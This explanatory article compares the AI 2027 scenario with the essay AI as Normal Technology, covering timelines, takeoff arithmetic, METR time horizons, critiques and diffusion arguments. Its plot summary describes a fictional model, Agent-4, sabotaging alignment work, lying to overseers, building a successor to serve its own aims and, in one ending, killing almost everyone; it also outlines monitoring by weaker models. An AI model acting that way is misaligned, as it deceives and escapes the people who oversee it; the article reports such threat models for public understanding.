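# AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: the two forecasts that framed the 2025 debate about AI

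## What are AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology?

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* are two long documents about the future of artificial intelligence that came out, by coincidence, twelve days apart in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over the work of AI research during 2027 and far surpass human ability by the end of that year. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades, with people in charge of it throughout. The two groups later wrote together, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that both documents had found many more readers than they expected. Within months, other writers on AI were trying to find a position between the two.

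### The scenario

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group, published AI 2027 as a website on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on the governance team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He already had a reputation as a forecaster. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had correctly predicted much of the next few years in a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", though the wave of AI-generated propaganda he expected never came. Eli Lifland, who held first place on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, wrote the first draft of the new scenario in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, joined that summer. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked on the forecasts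 of computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

The group wrote the first few months of the story, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending, then threw the result away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played out the situation as a game, and more than 100 people commented on the text. The story comes with research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals AI systems might acquire.

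AI 2027 is written as a story because many people talked about AI taking over but almost nobody had worked through what that would look like, Lifland told the podcast AXRP in episode *50* (2026). A concrete story gives critics something definite to disagree with. It also reaches readers who would never finish an abstract argument. US Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

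The plot follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Through 2025 and 2026, OpenBrain's AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) get steadily better at writing code, and the company uses them in its own research. In February 2027, China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of OpenBrain's best model. By March, OpenBrain has a model that outdoes the best human programmers, and by September it has another, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human. Progress in AI methods that would once have taken a year now takes a week. Then the company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work meant to make AI systems behave as intended. Someone leaks their memo to the New York Times, and the White House forms a committee of officials and executives, which has to decide whether to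 stop using Agent-4 and risk losing a two-month lead over China.

At this point the AI Futures Project lets the reader choose an ending. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own aims, officials come to depend on the successor, and robot factories spread across special economic zones. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their rival AIs with a joint one. The deal is a sham because the AIs that design the joint AI make it serve their own aims, and in mid-2030 the joint AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

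In the "slowdown" ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks down Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it off. Dozens of outside researchers join, and the company returns to a design that reasons in plain English, which humans can read. Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028, but this time the American AI does what its makers intend. People survive, though few of them have much say. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expected power in the good case to go to a few dozen technology executives and government officials, and called the result "technofeudalism".

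The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first because it seemed more plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending partly to show what success might involve and partly, Lifland told AXRP, because they worried that a single ending would make them look surer than they were. He also said they had tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving the technical problem within a few months, but could not make the international politics believable. The slowdown ending therefore needs some luck, and the team says explicitly that they do not recommend it as a plan. They published their recommendation in July 2026 as another scenario, AI 2040: Plan A. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China strike a verified deal that holds superintelligence back until 2040.

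### The essay

The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, on 15 April 2025. The two were already well known for AI Snake Oil, a newsletter about the present-day uses and failures of AI. The essay runs to more than 15,000 words and has no characters or timeline of events. It quickly became the most influential work either had produced, and they renamed the newsletter after it and began turning it into a book, which they plan to publish in 2027.

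Narayanan and Kapoor use the sentence "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool. They predict that its large economic and social effects will take decades, because someone has to turn each new method into a usable product, and people, firms and laws then have to adjust to the product. They argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a scientific breakthrough. In the future they describe, AI is far more advanced than in 2025, and a growing share of human work consists of directing and checking it. They recommend that governments build resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, instead of trying to stop the technology from spreading. They think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would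 do real damage if AI turned out to be normal.

*AI as Normal Technology* sets out a worldview and does not try to answer the large literature on superintelligence point by point. It argues against treating AI as something like a separate species, a way of thinking common to utopians and doomsayers. The essay appealed to some people in charge of AI strategy in various industries. Its authors report that many of them had already been thinking along similar lines but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype.

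The two forecasts are hard to compare because they take different forms. AI 2027 gives specific months and numbers, which anyone can check against events. AI as Normal Technology describes what Narayanan and Kapoor call the median outcome, without putting probabilities on it. When Kokotajlo and his co-authors asked them what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. Pressed about 2035 or 2045, they declined to write a scenario, saying that the exercise only makes sense to someone who already holds the other worldview. Their position is coherent, but it gives critics fewer specific claims to test. They did make some testable predictions, such as that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events like elections.

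### The vocabulary

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the period between AI that can automate AI research and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Someone can expect a late timeline and a fast takeoff, with automated AI research arriving only in 2045 but superintelligence following within months. In the AI 2027 story, the first superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December, so the takeoff lasts about nine months.

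Recursive self-improvement drives a takeoff that fast. AI improves the methods used to make AI, so each generation helps build a better one. OpenBrain's models first speed up the human researchers and eventually replace them.

Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the idea, as usually presented, incoherent. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar, but the term has so many meanings that the two groups had to agree on one before they could write anything together. Their joint statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

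Diffusion is the spread of a technology into real use, including the changes in habits, firms and rules that use requires. A company can release a new AI product to everyone with an internet connection in a day, but an accounting firm needs much longer to reorganise its work around that product, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish diffusion from the invention of new AI methods and the development of products, and most of their argument depends on that distinction.

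The remaining two terms concern safety. Alignment means making an AI system's own aims and behaviour match what people intend. Control means limiting the harm a system can do, whatever its aims, by outside means such as monitoring, audits and restricted access. OpenBrain tries both. For alignment, it trains its models on a written list of goals and rules, hoping that they will adopt these as their own. For control, it has copies of an older, weaker model check a newer one's output and flag anything suspicious. Perfect alignment would leave little need for control, but even a badly aligned system could do useful work without much danger if control worked perfectly.

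### Two misreadings

Both titles have misled people. Many readers took "normal" to mean "nothing special", and thought Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptics who considered AI overrated. But the essay's second sentence counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, and added that normal does not mean predictable either. Cars and social media had effects that nobody could have worked out from the engineering, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but doubted it would convey their disagreement with people who think AI is an exception to the usual rules.

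The same misunderstanding surfaced when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users found the model disappointing, and interest in AI as Normal Technology surged, as though a weak product had confirmed its forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay, found this odd. AI as Normal Technology had predicted that AI's effects would come slowly even if the technology improved fast, not that it would stop improving. A legal scholar reviewing the essay for Jotwell praised the label as a catchphrase and predicted that people would misinterpret it, though in constructive ways.

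AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, which is the mode of the forecast. Many people, including journalists, misread the title as a confident prediction that AGI would arrive that year. A forecast's median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AGI has arrived, and it can be much later than the mode. If someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and spreads the other 80 percent evenly over the following three decades, their mode is 2027, but their median falls in the late 2030s.

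When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 while the group was drafting, but he moved it to 2028 two months before publication. The group kept 2027 in the story because it was still the most likely year, and because moving everything back would have meant a lot of rewriting. On launch day, Alexander told his readers to think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of things going that fast or faster.

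This qualification applies to the date the takeoff begins, not to its pace afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* page describes the climb during 2027, from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI better than all humans at everything, as roughly its authors' median guess, though they thought it could plausibly go five times slower or faster. It is therefore a mistake to discount the whole story as a deliberately extreme case.

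In early 2026 several newspapers, including the Guardian, reported that the authors had pushed back their forecast. Their medians had moved later, but the reports exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with newer medians. The group replied in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, where they also conceded that they had not displayed the original medians very prominently. The title also contributed to the misunderstanding, since readers were likely to take a document named after a year as a prediction about that year.

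### What both sides accepted from the start

Neither document argues that AI is weak or about to stall. AI 2027 opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they cannot see past the advanced AI they describe, but they do not claim that progress will stop there. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, similarly, could usefully have thought about factories but not about computers. In their joint statement in Asterisk later in 2025, both groups agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor went further, writing that in the long run AI could automate most cognitive tasks, as machines have taken over most physical work.

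## How does AI 2027 get from coding agents to superintelligence?

AI companies already use their own models to write code, and writing code is a large part of AI research. The AI 2027 scenario starts from this fact. In it, coding agents speed up research until one model can do all of the coding. That model speeds up research further, until another can do all of the research, and the automated researchers then produce superintelligence.

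AI 2027 tracks this progression with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. The multiplier covers only progress from better methods. The AI Futures Project attributed about half of AI progress at the time to better methods and the other half to more computing power, or compute.

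### From coding agents to automated research

In the story, OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 with a model called Agent-1. Agent-1 solves well-specified programming problems extremely quickly but fails at simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating a video game it has not played before. It is very useful to people who split a day's work into small pieces and check the results.

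By January 2027 an improved Agent-1 can double the pace of research, and its successor, Agent-2, can triple it. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. It is weaker at judging which experiments are worth running ("research taste"), and about three quarters of OpenBrain's scientists are still better than it at this.

In March 2027, thousands of Agent-2 copies help OpenBrain find two new methods. The first lets a model carry its reasoning forward as long lists of numbers instead of written words. The lists can hold over a thousand times more information, but people cannot read them. The second is a training loop. OpenBrain lets many copies of a model think for a long time and keeps only the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players,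 learned this way. Such loops had worked mainly where a computer could check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In the story, the models can now judge answers well enough to extend the loop to tasks with no clear right answer.

The result is Agent-3, a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because experiments take time to run and people have to choose them. OpenBrain therefore has Agent-3 work on training exercises for the skills it lacks, mainly research taste and coordination in large teams. By the end of the summer, the company has AI that outperforms its best researchers.

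AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in compute, methods and test scores. From 2027, the forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development, which has no track record to extend.

### The race with China

OpenBrain focuses on automating research because it is racing American competitors and China. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government pools its researchers and sends most new chips to a single site, but China's models are still weaker. A company with a better model does faster research, so a small lead tends to grow.

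In AI 2027, China tries to catch up by stealing OpenBrain's model weights. The AI Futures Project estimated that even Agent-1's weights would raise China's research speed by nearly 50 percent. Chinese leaders suspect that a theft will work only once, so they wait for Agent-2 and steal it in February 2027. The US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in response, but they do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The White House also adds soldiers and intelligence officers to OpenBrain's security team.

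The theft matters most at the end of the story, when officials who might have paused Agent-4 have only a two-month lead over China. The speed of the takeoff does not depend on the theft. Without China in the story, OpenBrain's researchers would get the same help from the same models, though they might feel freer to stop.

### The takeoff arithmetic

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that speed in *Takeoff Forecast*. They first estimated how long each step would take human researchers with no AI help and a fixed stock of computers, then divided that time by the multiplier they estimated at each milestone. The table gives their median estimates, with the dates from the story.

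| Milestone | Date in the story | Progress multiplier | Years to the next milestone, humans alone | Years to the next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best engineer's coding, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's whole job, faster and more cheaply | August 2027 | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
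| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 | – | – |

AI 2027 estimates that the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one would take about 19 years of human research. It defines the superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best human researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as the best is above the company's median researcher. It assumes that building an AI as good as the median researcher takes ten years of human research and that matching the best takes five more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. It also assumes diminishing returns, so each further jump of the same size multiplies the total by 1.5 again. Two more jumps bring it to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years. The superhuman AI researcher already matches the best human, so 15 of those years are done and 19 remain.

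With a multiplier of 25, those 19 years take 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76 of a year, or about nine months. But the AI keeps improving along the way, and by the end of the step the multiplier is 250. If it grows exponentially as the work proceeds, the time is

(19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years,

where ln 10, about 2.3, is the natural logarithm of the tenfold rise. The step takes between three and four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the same median from a simulation that drew each input from a range.

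AI 2027 gives a median estimate of about a year to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, a few months later than in the story. The 80 percent interval for that date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

The interval is that wide because the inputs are mostly guesses. The forecast's range for the human-only time is 2.3 to 380 years for the worked step and 2.4 to a million years for the last step. The forecast gets the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 by listing ways in which nearly free coding would save time elsewhere, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts, and multiplying the estimated gains. The same procedure gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which the authors thought was too high, so they relied on informal surveys that pointed to about 25. In one survey,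 they asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best people. The arithmetic is sound, but the result cannot be more reliable than answers like these. In December 2025 the authors added a notice saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

One common objection is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If researchers spend a tenth of their time on something AI cannot speed up, the argument goes, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also make the slow part more productive. Even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets any quicker, an AI that picks much better experiments could more than double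 the pace, because researchers would learn more from each one. The reply is logically sound, but it depends mostly on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that AI could eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times better than top humans do, mainly because they see no sign of a ceiling among the best human researchers.

Forecasters also disagree about how quickly returns to research diminish. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implies that each doubling of total research effort doubles the value of AI's research labour about four times. Tom Davidson, who published an earlier takeoff model in 2023, first put that figure at 2 and later at 1.2. Improvements speed up if the figure is above 1 and slow down if it is below. Davidson's later estimate is only just above 1, and everyone involved expects the figure to fall as AI approaches the limits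 of what is possible.

All of this concerns research inside one company. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as compute, from those that slow automation of the economy, such as building factories and changing regulations. The takeoff forecast addresses only the first kind, arguing that smarter researchers get more out of the same computers.

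### Time horizons

The takeoff forecast assumes the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. That date comes from a separate supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to an AI model. The model's time horizon is how long a task takes skilled people when the model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon is about five times shorter.

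METR's first report, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By March 2026 the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explained that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks left hard enough to tell the best models apart. METR then added harder tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers.

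Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness matters more for the superhuman AI researcher than for the superhuman coder, since designing a good test takes something like research taste.

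To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland started from six months of real work at 80 percent reliability. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and the people METR timed were not always experts and did not know the code beforehand. His 80 percent interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

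### Why the shape of the curve matters

The forecast also depends on whether the doublings keep the same pace. In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance, and Jurkovic 40 percent, that growth would be superexponential, with doublings getting faster, even before AI began to speed up research. They reasoned that the same planning skills carry over from long tasks to longer ones. For a person, moving from one-month to two-month projects is a smaller leap than moving from one-day to two-day projects. They modelled superexponential growth by making each doubling take 10 percent less time than the one before.

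If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and so on. Ten doublings take 26 months and twenty take 35. The whole infinite series adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon reaches any length, even a million years, before month 40. If every doubling takes four months, ten take 40 months and twenty take 80, and the horizon keeps growing but never becomes infinite.

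In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability. Getting from there to Lifland's figure of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes about 16 doublings. With his median doubling time of 4.5 months, that takes about six years (until 2031) if the doubling time stays constant, and about three (until 2028) if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Neither date accounts for AI's help with research. The data available in 2025 could not settle which of these two curves was right. Horizons had grown faster since 2024, but Lifland and Jurkovic noted that only a few data points showed it.

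### Criticism of the timeline model

In 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model's equations and code. One of its main objections was to the superexponential curve, which reaches infinity on a nearly fixed date and so gives an early arrival almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The blogger also found that a graph the authors had circulated did not match the model's typical output, and that the forecast's two methods implied inconsistent rates of progress.

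The authors accepted much of this. They apologised for the graph and later replaced it, and they withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth, but they kept the curve itself. Lifland replied that anyone who assumes a much lower starting point should also assign a lower chance to superexponential growth. In a May 2025 revision of the model, he made that chance start low and rise as horizons lengthen, and he took better account of diminishing returns to research. These changes moved the time-horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029. In December 2025 the authors also disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, which had made the other method's median about nine months too early.

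The other method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks with numerical scores. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, probably in 2026. They then added time for everything the benchmark leaves out, such as handling very large codebases and working without automatic feedback. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates of the added time. Lifland's medians add up to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and FutureSearch's to about 75. They differed most on working without feedback, for which Lifland allowed six months and FutureSearch 18.

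The median dates from this method were 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Allowing for factors outside the model moved them to 2028, 2030 and 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch explained that governments might intervene, and that leading companies might stumble or might not make superhuman coding their top priority. The forecasters all used the same list of gaps, but their medians spanned five years because much depended on judgement.

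The list might also be incomplete. A critic in the LessWrong exchange *Comments on AI 2027* argued that people are bad at guessing what a task requires, so closing the known gaps tends to reveal new ones. The respondent said that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously remote from real work, but conceded that people had once thought of chess as a test of general intelligence. Lifland had included a gap for unknown difficulties but allowed less than six months for it.

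*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can handle inside the companies. At 80 percent success, estimates on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in AI 2027 were more than 100 times too long for both. Lifland had expected a gap between tests and real work, so he required ten years on METR's scale to represent six months of real work. Naam's figures suggest that this factor of 20 was too small.

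### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo's forecasting record is one reason people took the scenario seriously. His successful predictions in "What 2026 Looks Like" included models that reason step by step in text, the use of more compute when running models to get better answers, sweeping American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. But those predictions covered a period when people still did nearly all AI research, so they are weak evidence that he can forecast a takeoff.

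The AI Futures Project's own review of its forecast, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5 percent. The forecast also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. Most of its qualitative predictions held up, but the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the story gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months.

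How accurately AI 2027 predicted time horizons depends on which curve one uses. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80 percent reliability. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took this as strong evidence against AI 2027, whose graph showed four hours by the end of the year, but that graph was faulty. Horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace it showed, and at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027.

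In the same kind of run, models needed a time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was 27 hours at only 50 percent reliability. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then and companies may have better models internally. Even so, public models look well behind the pace needed for March 2027.

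Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of AI 2027's pace and used 75 percent as their working figure. They counted the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss, since they had seen no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects. Their worst quantitative error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, though they suspected they had chosen a poor survey to measure it.

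They also used the grade to revise the date for automated coding. AI 2027 allows 1.75 years from April 2025 to reach it. At 75 percent of that speed it would take 2.33 years, until mid-2027, and at 60 percent it would take until early 2028. This is a reasonable check on the first half of the forecast, but the forecasters are grading themselves. The grades also cover only the years they forecast by extending trends, so someone who expects the takeoff never to happen could accept all of them.

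### How the dates have moved

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast when AI companies would have a superhuman coder, which has to work thirty times faster than the company's best engineer and run in thirty times as many copies as the company has engineers. Its authors have since changed both their dates and the milestones they forecast. Since December 2025 they have forecast the automated coder, a somewhat lower bar that is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. The medians in their joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor are for strong AGI, which is a much higher bar.

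| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 model | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Only the last three rows are directly comparable. Lifland's January 2030 forecast is for an easier milestone than his original 2030 forecast, so in August 2026 he probably still expected the original milestone a little later than he had when AI 2027 came out.

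The longest delay came with *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates more than a year earlier, because METR's newer data showed faster growth and coding agents had become far more useful. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one.

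By August they were less comfortable with time horizons. Nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, so they added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. The full model gives earlier dates because its trend speeds up as automation approaches.

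The starting value is uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2, with everything else unchanged, moves the forecast from Kokotajlo's simple calculation back by about a year. A reader commenting on the August post raised the more basic objection that a large speed-up for human programmers does not show that AI could manage without them.

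All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the authors chose the inputs for all three, and acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland kept his forecast later than the model's because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes, as the first one had. His 80 percent interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. The August dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition the authors had not applied consistently before. They moved their dates again in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

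## Why does the normal-technology view expect change to take decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of AI 2027's dates for coding ability and still expect the economic effects to take decades. Faster AI research directly speeds up the invention of better methods, but not the work of building products and adjusting to them.

### The four stages

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides the path from research to economic effects into four stages, treating individuals' decisions to use AI separately from the wider changes that follow. Narayanan and Kapoor adapted this scheme from research on how earlier technologies spread. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the stages with software:

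| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps people at work | Models can do things that they cannot do reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
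| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of the past ten years. The essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. This limit, on how fast methods improve, matters least of the four, because the argument would still work if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

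General AI methods make products easier to build, but developers still have to do some of the work for each product. Language models have made a translation app almost trivial to write. Social media companies also use general machine learning to choose what people see, yet the software around it can run to about a million lines of hand-written code. That example is dated because coding agents can now write much of this code, but someone still has to decide what it should do.

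Users then have to learn what a product is good for. Programmers, for example, first tried "vibe coding", describing a program to an AI and accepting more or less whatever it writes. They found this worked poorly for software that customers depend on, and developed more careful methods.

Adaptation is the slowest stage because it often requires many people to change together. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are now obvious. In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that adaptation takes decades and had not really started even in software, where workers took up AI early. He speculated that companies might eventually make their own software instead of buying it, which might leave little need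 for software companies.

The delays add up because each stage depends on the others. A firm cannot reorganise around a product that does not exist yet, and developers often learn what to fix only by watching people use the product. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman considered this feedback the main reason for slow progress, since each round of improvement has to wait for the previous one to reach users. If a round takes six months of research, six months of product development and two years of use, cutting the research time to zero would shorten it only from three years to two and a half.

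In practice the stages overlap. Researchers train the next model while firms are still getting used to the last one, and some products can improve with much less than two years of use. The argument is strongest for benefits that depend on reorganising work, as they did in its main historical example.

### Electric factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced steam power with electric power and left the rest of the building as it was. They expected their factories to become much more efficient, but they gained very little.

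Electricity made factories much more productive only after owners reorganised them. Owners could now send power to each machine, so they could arrange machines in the order of production instead of around a central engine. This required new buildings and new ways of organising and controlling the work, which firms in many industries had to discover by experiment. Workers gained more autonomy, and employers changed how they hired and trained them. The economic historian Paul David found that the gains barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

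Narayanan compares those first electric factories to today's plans for AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for human workers. An agent that takes over one person's tasks in an otherwise unchanged office may add as little benefit as an electric motor did in a steam-age factory. He doesn't expect AI companies to work out how to rearrange offices, just as power companies did not do so for factories.

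Newman questioned this comparison because factories had to adapt to electricity, whereas AI may be flexible enough to adapt itself to a job. A capable AI could also suggest a better floor plan, which an electric motor could not. If most of the 40 years went into finding the right layout, AI might shorten that search considerably. It would do less to shorten the time needed to replace buildings, retrain workers and settle disputes over who gives up what. Electrification therefore shows that firms can own a powerful technology for decades before they see much benefit, but it is weak evidence that AI will take equally long. Narayanan and Kapoor add that computers and the internet also took several decades, which makes the pattern more convincing, but those technologies could not do any of the reorganising either.

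### Test scores and useful work

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people overestimate how useful AI already is because they rely too much on benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, the test for American lawyers. The exam mostly tests the ability to recall and apply legal knowledge, which language models do well, and leaves out much of lawyers' daily work. It therefore has poor construct validity as a test of whether AI can practise law, meaning it does not measure what people take it to measure.

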